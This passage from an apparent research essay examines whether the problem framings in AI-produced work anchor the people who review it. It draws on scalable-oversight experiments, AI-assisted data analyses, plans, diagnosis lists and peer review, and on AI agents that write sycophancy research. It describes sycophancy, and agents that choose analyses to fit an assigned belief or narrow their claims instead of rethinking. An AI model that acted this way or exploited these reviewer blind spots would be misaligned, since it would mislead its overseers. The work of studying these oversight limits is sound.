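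Sometimes the students wrote a first version and asked ChatGPT to improve it. At other times they let it produce central parts of the review, including complete rewrites of the research questions and the inclusion and exclusion criteria. One group began by asking about "the state of the art" of AI in people management. ChatGPT responded that this was too broad to investigate and suggested asking which topics, contexts and patterns of AI use the literature reports. The new question is easier to answer, but it covers what researchers have written about and no longer clearly covers what works. The suggested wording also limited the review to English-language publications from 2020 to 2025. The published exchange doesn't show whether the students or ChatGPT first proposed those limits.

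Another group of students asked for more exclusion criteria than inclusion criteria "to make selection easier". ChatGPT endorsed this as a way to simplify the work, and the students recorded no discussion of the relevant studies it might exclude. Here the students wanted to narrow the review, and ChatGPT made it easy to do so.

Ribeiro and Hida planned for students to do each stage by hand before using AI, but the groups didn't keep to this order. The study had no separate control group, and the researchers say they weren't trying to measure AI's causal effect. The students were also learning the method under severe time pressure and might have chosen narrow criteria even without AI. The report establishes that people sometimes hand these choices to an AI and accept the result with little discussion, but it can't show how often this happens or whether unaided students would have considered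 more alternatives.

### Does the number of ideas show the range of framings?

Counting a reviewer's ideas is a poor way to measure the range of their framings. Suppose a reviewer of the sycophancy paper uses AI and suggests eight improvements: more quiz questions, harder questions, questions in other languages, and five kinds of firmer objection. All eight stay within the AI's framing, which measures success by the share of correct answers the chatbot abandons. Another reviewer makes only two suggestions, but goes beyond that framing by proposing to read conversations that led to complaints and to check whether the chatbot still accepts valid corrections.

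Research on decision objectives, the things a decision should achieve, supports the same conclusion. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* describes a study in which AI-generated sets of objectives did well on several criteria but tended to be redundant and incoherent. When the researchers combined two techniques for improving them, the sets became smaller, more focused and more logically organised, so judging them only by the number of objectives would have made them seem worse.

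Counting distinct categories, as the startup experiment did, removes the repetition but doesn't measure similarity between people. Suppose 100 reviewers with AI help all consider the same four framings, while 100 unaided reviewers consider only two each, but not all the same two, and cover 15 between them. AI would then have doubled the average per reviewer while reducing the group's total from 15 to four.

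Checking each framing separately against the unaided baseline would reveal such a loss. The INSEAD team may already have the data, because the registered design required every student to write a problem statement. Students in the no-AI and options-only groups were supposed to identify the causes of the company's decline without AI, so together they form an unaided baseline about twice the size of the full-help group. Comparing the causes each group named would show whether any disappeared when the model helped formulate the problem.

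## Do people who check AI output question the problem or only the answer?

In most experiments on checking AI output, the experimenters set the problem and ask participants only whether the AI's answer is right. Much of this work belongs to scalable oversight, research on how people can correctly judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. These experiments can show that people anchor on an AI's answer, but not whether they would question an AI's choice of problem. Studies of AI-written data analyses, plans and lists of diagnoses come closer to testing this.

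### Judging answers that are usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments with people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In Study 1, 192 people each answered one two-choice question on each of four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and said how confident they were, then questioned a language model and revised their guess. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

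The probability people gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the model. Some deference was sensible, since somebody who knows no Lojban should lean towards a source that is usually right. The harder task was to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, and people managed this only partly. Recchia and colleagues measured the shifts in log-odds:

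log-odds of p = ln(p / (1 − p))

People moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started with 53% confidence in that answer would end at about 84% if it was right and 72% if it was wrong.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants either caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining its responses to different questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong. It would also fail against a framing that leaves something out. For example, the invented sycophancy paper doesn't mention stubbornness, so it contains no contradictions on that subject for a reviewer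 to find.

Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This group moved 1.07 in log-odds towards the model's answer, compared with 1.60 for the others, which is equivalent to moving from 53% to about 77% instead of 85%. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the arguments did not produce a significantly larger improvement. Their stated probabilities were less accurate on average, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

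In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and others, people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that participants did well by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy requires no skill at evaluating the model's arguments, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer everything the person can.

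### Checking that makes people more confident in wrong answers

Participants in Study 2 had more time and could use the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and were paid $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a probability, read the AI's explanation of its answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of research questions the AI had written to help them check its answer.

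The AI's list of research questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people who didn't have it were right 74% of the time. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert well, so better questions might have helped.

More worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened among the later participants, although they could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of its claims. The reviewer in the sycophancy example could make the same mistake. Recomputing the confidence interval and finding no leaked test questions are real checks, but neither is evidence that the score measures the right thing.

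Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation. A question that misleads a language model may also mislead somebody searching the web, because both rely on similar sources. If so, people who never saw the AI's answer would also have tended towards the wrong one.

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the research without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The AI's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, leaving nearly everyone close to the AI's own 75%. But ten people are too few to establish this, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign them at random.

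Medical studies also find that AI answers influence the people who check them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, participants moved on average about halfway from their own first estimate to the AI's, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning. In both studies, the AI gave people a specific answer to accept or reject.

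### Marketing professionals and AI-written analyses

A reviewer has more to question in a data analysis than in a single answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that a scientific question rarely determines a unique analysis, so an AI agent has to choose which variables, observations and models to use and which results to emphasise. In that study, agents assigned a belief tended to choose final analyses that supported it. A reviewer who checks only the final analysis may find no mistakes and never learn that another reasonable choice would have led to a different conclusion.

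In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) studied whether marketing and sales professionals notice such choices. Ten participants read AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a hypothetical television company. They saw a description of the methods and results but not the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 fee. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing any shortcomings.

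The researchers didn't plant the flaws. They took a language model's own analyses, made sure that the descriptions matched the code, and identified problems with the approach. They classified each flaw by the knowledge needed to spot it. For the question of anchoring, it is more useful to classify flaws by whether they concern how the AI carried out the task or how it framed it:

| Flaw in the AI's analysis | Where it lies | Who noticed, out of 10 |
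|---|---|---|
| Tested one price, although the task gave a range of $800 to $1,200 | Execution | 5 |
| Considered only the levels of spending and other factors seen in past data when looking for ways to increase sales | Scope | 0 |
| Left out useful new variables for predicting sales | Candidate explanations | 0 |
| Ignored the season when explaining sudden peaks in sales | Candidate explanations | A minority |

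People caught the execution flaw more often than any of the framing flaws. The instructions gave the range of prices, so people could find the execution flaw by comparing the analysis with the task. To notice the framing flaws, they had to think of something that neither the task nor the analysis mentioned. Virk and Liu likewise report that participants flagged explicit errors more often than omissions.

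This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only one execution flaw and ten participants. It also has no unaided baseline. Most marketing professionals would probably mention holidays if asked why television sales suddenly peak, but the researchers didn't ask the participants before showing them the AI's explanation. The participants may have overlooked the season because the AI did, or because they were tired of reading about statistics.

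Some flaws went further and changed the question. One task asked what drives sales growth that lasts several weeks, but the AI measured which factors correlated with sales in the same week. Answering the wrong question in this way is called an error of the third kind, and a reader could check every correlation without noticing it.

Virk and Liu suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to see in ordinary paragraphs and that people couldn't imagine alternatives to them. In a second survey, 18 new participants read analyses divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks, each step also came with two alternatives from the AI. With clear steps, people described the AI's methods more fully, often following its outline. But the format clearly improved detection only for the pricing flaw, which 8 of 9 people noticed with the steps alone and only 4 of 9 noticed when the steps came with alternatives.

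The alternatives seemed to help with some tasks and hurt with others. People who saw them found the most flaws in tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7, while people who saw only the steps found more in tasks 2, 4 and 8. Virk and Liu suggest that technical alternatives overwhelmed people in some tasks but encouraged critical thinking in others.

The results may differ between odd- and even-numbered tasks simply because one group of nine participants was better at finding flaws, whichever format it saw. Each participant alternated between the two formats, so if they switched after every task, the people who saw alternatives in tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7 saw only the steps in tasks 2, 4 and 8. The survey therefore can't show that alternatives helped with any particular kind of task.

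The alternatives also stayed close to the AI's framing. For example, when the AI judged a sales forecast by its mean squared error, it offered two other statistical measures of accuracy as alternatives, but a manager might have wanted to know whether the forecast was good enough to set a budget. Listing other ways to do each step doesn't prompt a reader to ask whether the steps solve the right problem.

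### Starting from the AI's plan

Some AI systems show a plan before they begin, which gives people a chance to reject the whole approach. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about such plans. In the study, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

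Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed. A second group chose the most critical step and imagined what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions was the best way to reduce overreliance. In their simple comparison, people who did this accepted flawed work less often than people who imagined changes, but not significantly less often than people who did neither. But in a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, asking about assumptions reduced the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no prompt. The two analyses also give conflicting results on whether people gave more accurate feedback when the plan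 contained an error, so accurate and inaccurate feedback may be reversed in one of them. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment doesn't show that either prompt helps.

Both prompts also directed attention to steps the AI had already written. Participants could choose assumptions from another model-written list or add their own. No participant made a plan without the AI, so the experiment can't show which steps or goals they would have chosen themselves. Each kind of error appeared in a different task, so the results can't show whether people overlook a missing step more often than a wrong one.

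*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who could edit a simulated AI assistant's plans for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Their involvement could repair a poor plan, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also failed to make their trust match the assistant's performance, possibly because plausible plans misled them. People who are free to change a plan may therefore still not recognise when it needs changing.

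Researchers can't tell whether an AI's plan displaces a better one unless they know what people plan without it. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with 20 programmers, who did some tasks with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and different ones with no outside help. Using different tasks makes sense because programmers can't forget a solution they have already seen. However, these programmers were writing code with an assistant, while a reviewer judges someone else's finished work.

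### Why two fixed answers can't reveal a missing alternative

In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, one of the two answers on the page was always correct, so the AI couldn't hide the right answer even when it argued for the wrong one. A reviewer of a research paper can't rely on this, since the best explanation may not appear in the paper.

Consider what happens when the comparison that defines anchoring on a framing is applied to a question with answers A and B. Take any alternative *a* that is neither of them. Participants can only divide their probability between A and B, so nobody can record *a*, whether or not they have seen the AI's answer:

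measured anchoring, with respect to *a* = 0 − 0 = 0

The result would be zero even if the AI's answer had stopped every participant from thinking of *a*.

For one question in Study 2, for example, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI's list of research questions included whether there might be a more accurate translation than either option, but marked it as low priority. A participant who found a better third translation could not have given it as their answer. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that using two-answer questions limits what can be concluded from their experiments.

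The benefit of reading arguments for both sides is also harder to get outside such a test. The researchers could ask the model to argue for the other answer because they knew what it was. In the sycophancy example, someone would have to think of stubbornness before asking an AI to argue for it.

Adding a third option called "something else" wouldn't solve the problem. It would resemble the "all other problems" branch of the fault tree for a car that won't start, which people underweighted when the tree left out major causes. A low score for "something else" could mean that participants had considered other answers and rejected them, or that none had come to mind. Fixed answers can still measure whether people can tell a correct claim from an incorrect one, but participants need to answer in their own words to show what they have stopped considering.

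### Diagnoses missing from an AI's list

A small medical trial shows how researchers can do this and still know which answer is right. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 physicians descriptions of 16 real patients. The physicians had two minutes per patient to write down up to three possible diagnoses. A randomly chosen half also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. For eight patients, the researchers had made sure the correct diagnosis was not on the list.

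In those eight cases, physicians without the list gave the correct diagnosis 38.6% of the time, and physicians with it 30.7% of the time. The difference of 7.9 percentage points is an estimate of how much physicians anchored on the AI's options, which left out the correct diagnosis. But it could easily be due to chance. Each percentage comes from 88 answers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to 22 points. Detecting a real difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 570 answers in each group, or more if answers from the same physician tend to be similar.

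Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, later examined every diagnosis the physicians had written. Among physicians who saw the AI's list, 70.2% of diagnoses were on it, compared with 55.1% among those who didn't see it, a difference of 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 21.4).

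In the same data, physicians who saw the AI's list wrote an average of 0.8 diagnoses per patient that were not on it, compared with 1.2 for physicians who didn't see it. Both groups wrote nearly three diagnoses per patient in total, so the AI's suggestions replaced other diagnoses instead of adding to them, partly because the answer sheet had room for only three. Some replacements may have been improvements, but the difference between the groups was about as large in the eight cases where the correct diagnosis was missing from the list.

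Attending physicians, the most experienced group, were less affected than the others. Most of them said they had thought of their own diagnoses before looking at the list, whereas most interns said they had looked at it soon after reading the case. The groups were too small to separate the effect of experience from the effect of thinking of diagnoses before seeing the list.

A similar experiment on research review would need a study whose real explanation the experimenters know. They could train a chatbot to resist every correction, then have an AI write a paper that reports the chatbot's improved sycophancy score without mentioning stubbornness. One group would read that paper, a second would work unaided, and a third would read a version that lists stubbornness among several possible explanations and say which ones deserve a test.

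The third group would show how many reviewers recognise the problem once someone points it out. Suppose 70 of 100 reviewers in that group consider stubbornness worth testing, while 30 of 100 unaided reviewers raise it, as in the earlier example. The 40-percentage-point gap would come from reviewers failing to think of the explanation themselves, and it would be more than twice the 18 points lost to the AI's framing.

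## Do expert peer reviewers anchor, and what do they notice on their own?

Academic peer reviewers closely resemble people judging AI-produced research, because they know the field and write their criticisms in their own words. A randomised trial designed to detect anchoring in peer reviewers found no sign of it, although estate agents and judges do anchor on numbers in their own professions.

### Correcting a first impression

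At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then change their score, but often don't. At NeurIPS 2016, a leading AI conference, reviewers changed the score in only 9.8% of reviews. Authors complain that reviewers cling to their first impressions, but the replies may have been unconvincing.

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (2024) by giving reviewers a correction they could hardly dispute. They recruited 108 published computer science researchers, nearly all of them doctoral students, to review an invented paper during a 30-minute video call. Half saw an animated graph in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the rating rose only to 2.23. After this second group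 submitted their scores, the experimenter falsely blamed a technical fault for the frozen graph, showed them the full animation and let them revise. Blaming a fault kept reviewers from marking the authors down for a mistake, which would have looked like anchoring.

| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Full graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
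| Evaluation, or how well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have been lower than those of the group that saw the full graph from the start. Their revised Overall scores were 0.13 points lower and their revised Evaluation scores were slightly higher, but neither difference was significant.

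For the Overall score, this is weak evidence against anchoring. The published variances imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7 points for the remaining gap. The frozen graph had lowered first scores by only about 0.5 points, so the interval includes both a complete correction and no correction at all. If every reviewer had kept their first Overall score, the trial would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the anchoring.

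In the 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues write that they chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but that scores varied more than they had assumed. The sample seems to have been too small even for the average variance they assumed, since a standard calculation then gives a detectable difference of about 0.6 points for 100 participants. With the variance they found, it was about 0.7.

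The Evaluation score provides better evidence, although Liu and colleagues added it after registering the trial. Before the correction, a randomly chosen reviewer from the full-graph group had a 64% chance of giving a higher score than one from the frozen-graph group, counting ties as half. Afterwards the chance was 49% (95% confidence interval 38% to 59%), where 50% means no difference. Reviewers therefore seem to have corrected at least part, and perhaps all, of their first impression.

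The result doesn't extend to problem framings. The full graph showed reviewers exactly what to reconsider. Both groups also read about the same question and the same rating, so any influence of the authors' framing would have cancelled out in the comparison. A reviewer of the invented sycophancy paper could raise their score as appropriately as these participants did, as soon as the AI reported five more training runs, and still never ask whether the chatbot had become stubborn.

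### Following a colleague

Reviewers might also anchor on one another. Liu and colleagues report that a large randomised trial by Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence of herding, the tendency to follow other people's opinions, in reviewers' discussions at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They also mention an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious fellow reviewers.

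These results are compatible. A colleague's score is evidence about a paper, so a reviewer who changes their mind after seeing it isn't necessarily biased. Reviewers who don't herd can still be influenced by the manuscript. For example, three reviewers may ignore one another's opinions and all accept the paper's measure of success.

### When the main finding changes the scrutiny

Emerson and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing whether a manuscript can influence its reviewers. They sent each of 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between the treatments.

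Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. They found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the positive version's methods higher, although the methods sections were identical.

The reviewers seem to have let an attractive conclusion influence their judgment of the work behind it. Some extra suspicion of a negative result may be reasonable, because a careless trial can miss a real difference. But careless trials also produce false positives, and the same methods section should get the same score whatever the result. If reviewers judge AI-produced research the same way, they may be less likely to notice a flaw when the system reports success.

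The experiment can't show whether the positive finding made reviewers lenient or the negative one made them strict, because it had no baseline group that read the methods without any result. Both versions also had the same framing, so the experiment didn't test whether framing affects reviewers. It measured how many errors they found in the text, but a reviewer can overlook an error on the page and still think of a missing alternative, or the reverse.

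The two could be connected, though. If the sycophancy score had stayed at 42%, the reviewer might have looked for reasons why the training failed and wondered whether the quiz was a good test, but a drop to 17% gives them less reason to do so. Researchers could test this by showing one group of reviewers the sycophancy paper with the 42% result and another group the same paper with the 17% result, then comparing how many in each group question the score.

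### What people raise and AI reviewers miss

An AI's framing can only stop reviewers from considering an alternative if they would otherwise have thought of it. Two 2026 comparisons of human and AI reviews give a rough idea of what people contribute, by showing which criticisms they made that AI reviewers of the same work didn't. The human reviewers had read the authors' framing, so these comparisons aren't true unaided baselines.

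In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) used 72 projects from a graduate time series course at the University of Michigan. The projects modelled processes that can be observed only through incomplete data, such as the spread of an infection tracked through reported cases. About five students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked and combined their reviews. Four AI agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with different instructions, then reviewed the same reports and code.

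On average, each agent raised only 32% to 36% of the issues in the human reviews. All four missed 271 issues. The published counts imply that people raised roughly 580 in total, so the agents together missed nearly half of them, or about four per project. Claude sorted the 271 into themes:

| Theme | Issues | Example of a point from a human review |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | The introduction should describe the epidemic in the regions studied |
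| Statistical interpretation | 77 | A flat likelihood curve need not mean that the fitting failed |
| Presentation | 60 | A plot labelled "differenced data" showed differenced logarithms |
| Improving the model | 40 | Several waves of an epidemic call for more compartments in the model |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | A spike in cases may reflect one facility's backlog of reports |

The first theme includes whether the model suited the question, which directly challenges a project's framing. But many of the theme's 79 issues may be as minor as the request for a better introduction, so they can't all be counted as such challenges. Leaving out presentation, at most 211 issues could concern the framing, or about three per project, and the real number is probably much lower.

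The spike in cases is the best example of a missing alternative. The reviewer couldn't explain the spike from the project, so they searched the news and found that a facility near Atlanta had reported about 12,000 cases at once while catching up on the week's numbers. The AI agents had no internet access, so their failure to find this explanation is weak evidence of whether they would have looked for it.

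The figure of 271 may also be too high. An AI decided which human and AI criticisms matched. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of the matches and judged 75% clearly right and 7.4% wrong, but they didn't check the issues the AI had classified as missed. In one project, the code confused the number of people currently infected with the number of new cases. All four agents found the mistake, while the human reviewers noticed only that the noise in the model might be "a misfit". The AI that did the matching treated these as separate issues, although the mistake probably caused the problem the humans noticed.

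As this mistake shows, human reviewers overlook a lot too. The agent without special instructions raised about six major problems per project that weren't in the human reviews, many of them in code that people may not have had time to run. Giving agents a checklist of good statistical practice changed which problems they found, but didn't significantly change how many issues from the human reviews they matched. One agent with a checklist flagged missing comparisons with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without a checklist never did. But in another project, only the agent without a checklist noticed that the students had never rebuilt their model after adding immigration to it, which probably invalidated their main comparison.

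### Expert reviews of published research

Student reviewers may miss things that specialists would see. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied the original expert reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the manuscripts as first submitted. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

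The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those made by each paper's best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and most of these were correct.

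Human reviewers make criticisms that even good AI reviewers miss. The three AI reviewers together commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that people criticised, but made only 46.3% of the criticisms that people made. For example, a person and an AI might both object to the sycophancy score, but the AI might ask for more quiz questions while the person asks whether a quiz is the right test.

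The AI reviewers together missed 41% of the human criticisms that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported. The papers had about 25 human criticisms each, and roughly 40% met that standard, so the experts made about four good points per paper that none of the AI reviewers made. The estimate is rough, and some of the four will be the same point made by different people.

The number also depends on how many criticisms the AI reviewers may make. Kim and colleagues limited each to five per paper, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. In a later test with GPT-5.4, raising the limit from five to 15 increased the share of good human criticisms it matched from 27% to 42%. A higher limit might therefore leave fewer points that only people raise. As in the study of student projects, an AI judged which criticisms matched, but Kim and colleagues checked its judgments against 164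 pairs labelled by people and corrected the percentages for its errors.

Human reviewers differed from each other about as much as from the AI reviewers. Another person's review of the same paper contained 25.8% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a single AI's review contained 27.1%. AI reviewers overlapped much more among themselves. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, 20.9% of AI–AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3.4% of human–human pairs.

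Human reviewers criticized different things in the same manuscript, which is some evidence against a strong anchoring effect. But different criticisms can all stay within the authors' framing, and Kim and colleagues didn't count how many questioned it. In their examples, some reviewers do go beyond what the authors wrote. One reviewer of a chemistry paper said the authors should have included a common simulation method in their comparison, or at least mentioned it.

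Expert knowledge may also make reviewers less likely to question their field's conventions. The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know what was normal in a field. In one case, GPT-5.2 wrote that a particle physics paper should include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert called this irrelevant because such information normally stays within CERN, the laboratory that ran the experiment. The expert was probably right about what the authors could reasonably provide, but experts who follow a convention may give a low rating to criticism that challenges it.

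These comparisons show which points people raise before they see an AI's review, but not whether they would still raise them afterwards. To measure anchoring, researchers could give a random half of the reviewers the AI's review first and see which of the criticisms that only humans made disappear.

### AI feedback on finished reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, gave reviewers for its 2025 meeting AI feedback only after they had submitted their reviews. The system looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone, then emailed reviewers optional suggestions. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's own randomised trial, which covered more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers revised about a quarter of reviews,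 making them clearer and more informative.

In a survey, Chen and colleagues asked 51 reviewers who had received feedback what they had changed. Of these, 29 had edited their reviews, and 19 described the edits. Nine had added material such as explanations or examples, six had made their wording clearer, and five had given authors more concrete advice. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions". One reviewer who changed nothing complained that the suggestions concerned only how the review was expressed.

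The edits therefore seem to have developed points the reviewers had already made, as one would expect, since the feedback started from the reviewers' own comments. For example, when one reviewer objected that a paper had tested only one family of language models, the AI suggested asking the authors why they had chosen it. That question might produce a more useful exchange, but the criticism came from the reviewer.

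The survey can't show how often the feedback led reviewers to raise a new issue. More than half of the respondents had revised their reviews, compared with about a quarter of reviews in the trial, so people who found the feedback worth acting on may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also described their edits from memory. Comparing the criticisms in each review before and after feedback would show whether reviewers had added or dropped any issues.

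More experienced reviewers were less likely to make edits. The correlation was modest (−0.30) and was the only significant one among several that Chen and colleagues tested, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, experienced reviewers may have had less to improve or been more attached to what they had written. Such attachment would frustrate an author with a good reply, but it could also keep reviewers from dropping their own concerns when an AI doesn't raise them.

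The ICLR reviewers had the advantage of forming their views before the AI commented, but many other reviewers may not. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, in which over half of reviewers had used AI tools during peer review. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a paper's weaknesses before reading the paper closely is in much the same position as the interns who looked at an AI's list of diagnoses before thinking of their own.

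## How could an AI's framing survive human review of alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and its reviewers have unusually little to check a problem framing against. Researchers trying to improve a model's abilities can usually measure those abilities. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers often can't measure what they care about, because nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Alignment researchers have to measure proxies instead, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the advanced system.

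In many fields, a bad framing eventually fails. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and the theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Their argument is most convincing for dangers that appear only in very capable systems. People can notice sycophancy much sooner, as they did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

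Researchers are also still defining the problems. For example, Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that follows an instruction to lie, because a fix for one may not work for the other. Their deception tests cover only the first, but a reader told that a method reduces deception could easily assume it reduces both kinds of lying.

### From the abstract to the limitations

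Chen and colleagues published an abridged example of the short papers their AI agents wrote. The paper proposes a way to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, less sycophantic. The agent wrote it before training the model, so it reports no results, but it already contains most of the choices a reviewer might accept without question.

The abstract sets the threat model, an account of what could go wrong and how. Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as "caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding the truth". The agent's abstract describes the danger as a model that reverses its position under social pressure, and its title presents "stance-consistency" as the goal. A model can be consistent and wrong, so the agent has slightly changed the problem.

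The training data may carry this change further. The model answers a question, and a template objects, "Are you sure? I think it is ..." The same model then writes one reply that keeps the answer and another that gives in. The agent's training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the first reply more likely relative to the second by minimising

loss = −log σ(0.1 × (*k* − *g*))

Here *k* is the change since the start of training in the log-probability of the reply that keeps the answer, *g* is the same change for the reply that gives in, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct, so the examples have to be chosen so that the preferred answers are. The abstract calls these answers "evidence-consistent", but the published text doesn't describe a step that checks whether the first answer was right, though the unabridged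 paper may include one. If, hypothetically, the model was right 70% of the time, then without such a check 30% of the examples would reward it for defending a mistake. A reviewer who only confirmed that the code matched the formula wouldn't notice if the check were missing, and the result could be the stubborn chatbot described in the invented sycophancy paper.

According to the motivation section, models give in to users' objections because their earlier training rewarded agreement but not holding a position. A rival explanation is that the model is unsure and treats the objection as information, in which case teaching it to stand firm could make it less accurate when users are right. Chen and colleagues asked the agents to explain why the failure arises and why the method should help, but didn't ask for competing explanations. The agents also couldn't revise a paper after seeing the score,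 which stopped them from inventing a story to fit the result but also kept them from adding explanations that only the result would suggest. One such explanation is luck, since the winning method is the best of roughly 150 with noisy scores.

The scoring system supplies the baseline, which is the same model before training:

share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

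A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 on a test scored out of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score, but that figure doesn't show whether a one-sentence instruction in the prompt would have worked as well. The choice of baseline can decide a paper's conclusion. In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an agent developed a way to control a model's personality. The agent's headline claim no longer held when it gave a rival method the same training budget.

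People also chose the proxy measure. Chen and colleagues combined several sycophancy tests using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. This was sensible, because they found that methods optimised for a single test didn't generalise. An agent free to choose its own measure might have used only one test, and a reviewer might have accepted that choice.

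The example paper has no limitations section, because its format doesn't include one. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues discussed their limitations, and both human reviewers judged the discussion adequate, though they rejected the papers. One wrote that the agent sometimes overstated its limitations. When AI reviewers raised fundamental objections to drafts, the agents tended to add caveats and narrow their claims instead of rethinking the work. A paper can therefore include an honest account of its experiments' weaknesses but no discussion of whether the experiments address the right question. A long list of admitted weaknesses might even reassure reviewers that nothing important is missing, just as an incomplete fault tree can look complete.

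### Ten failures chosen by people

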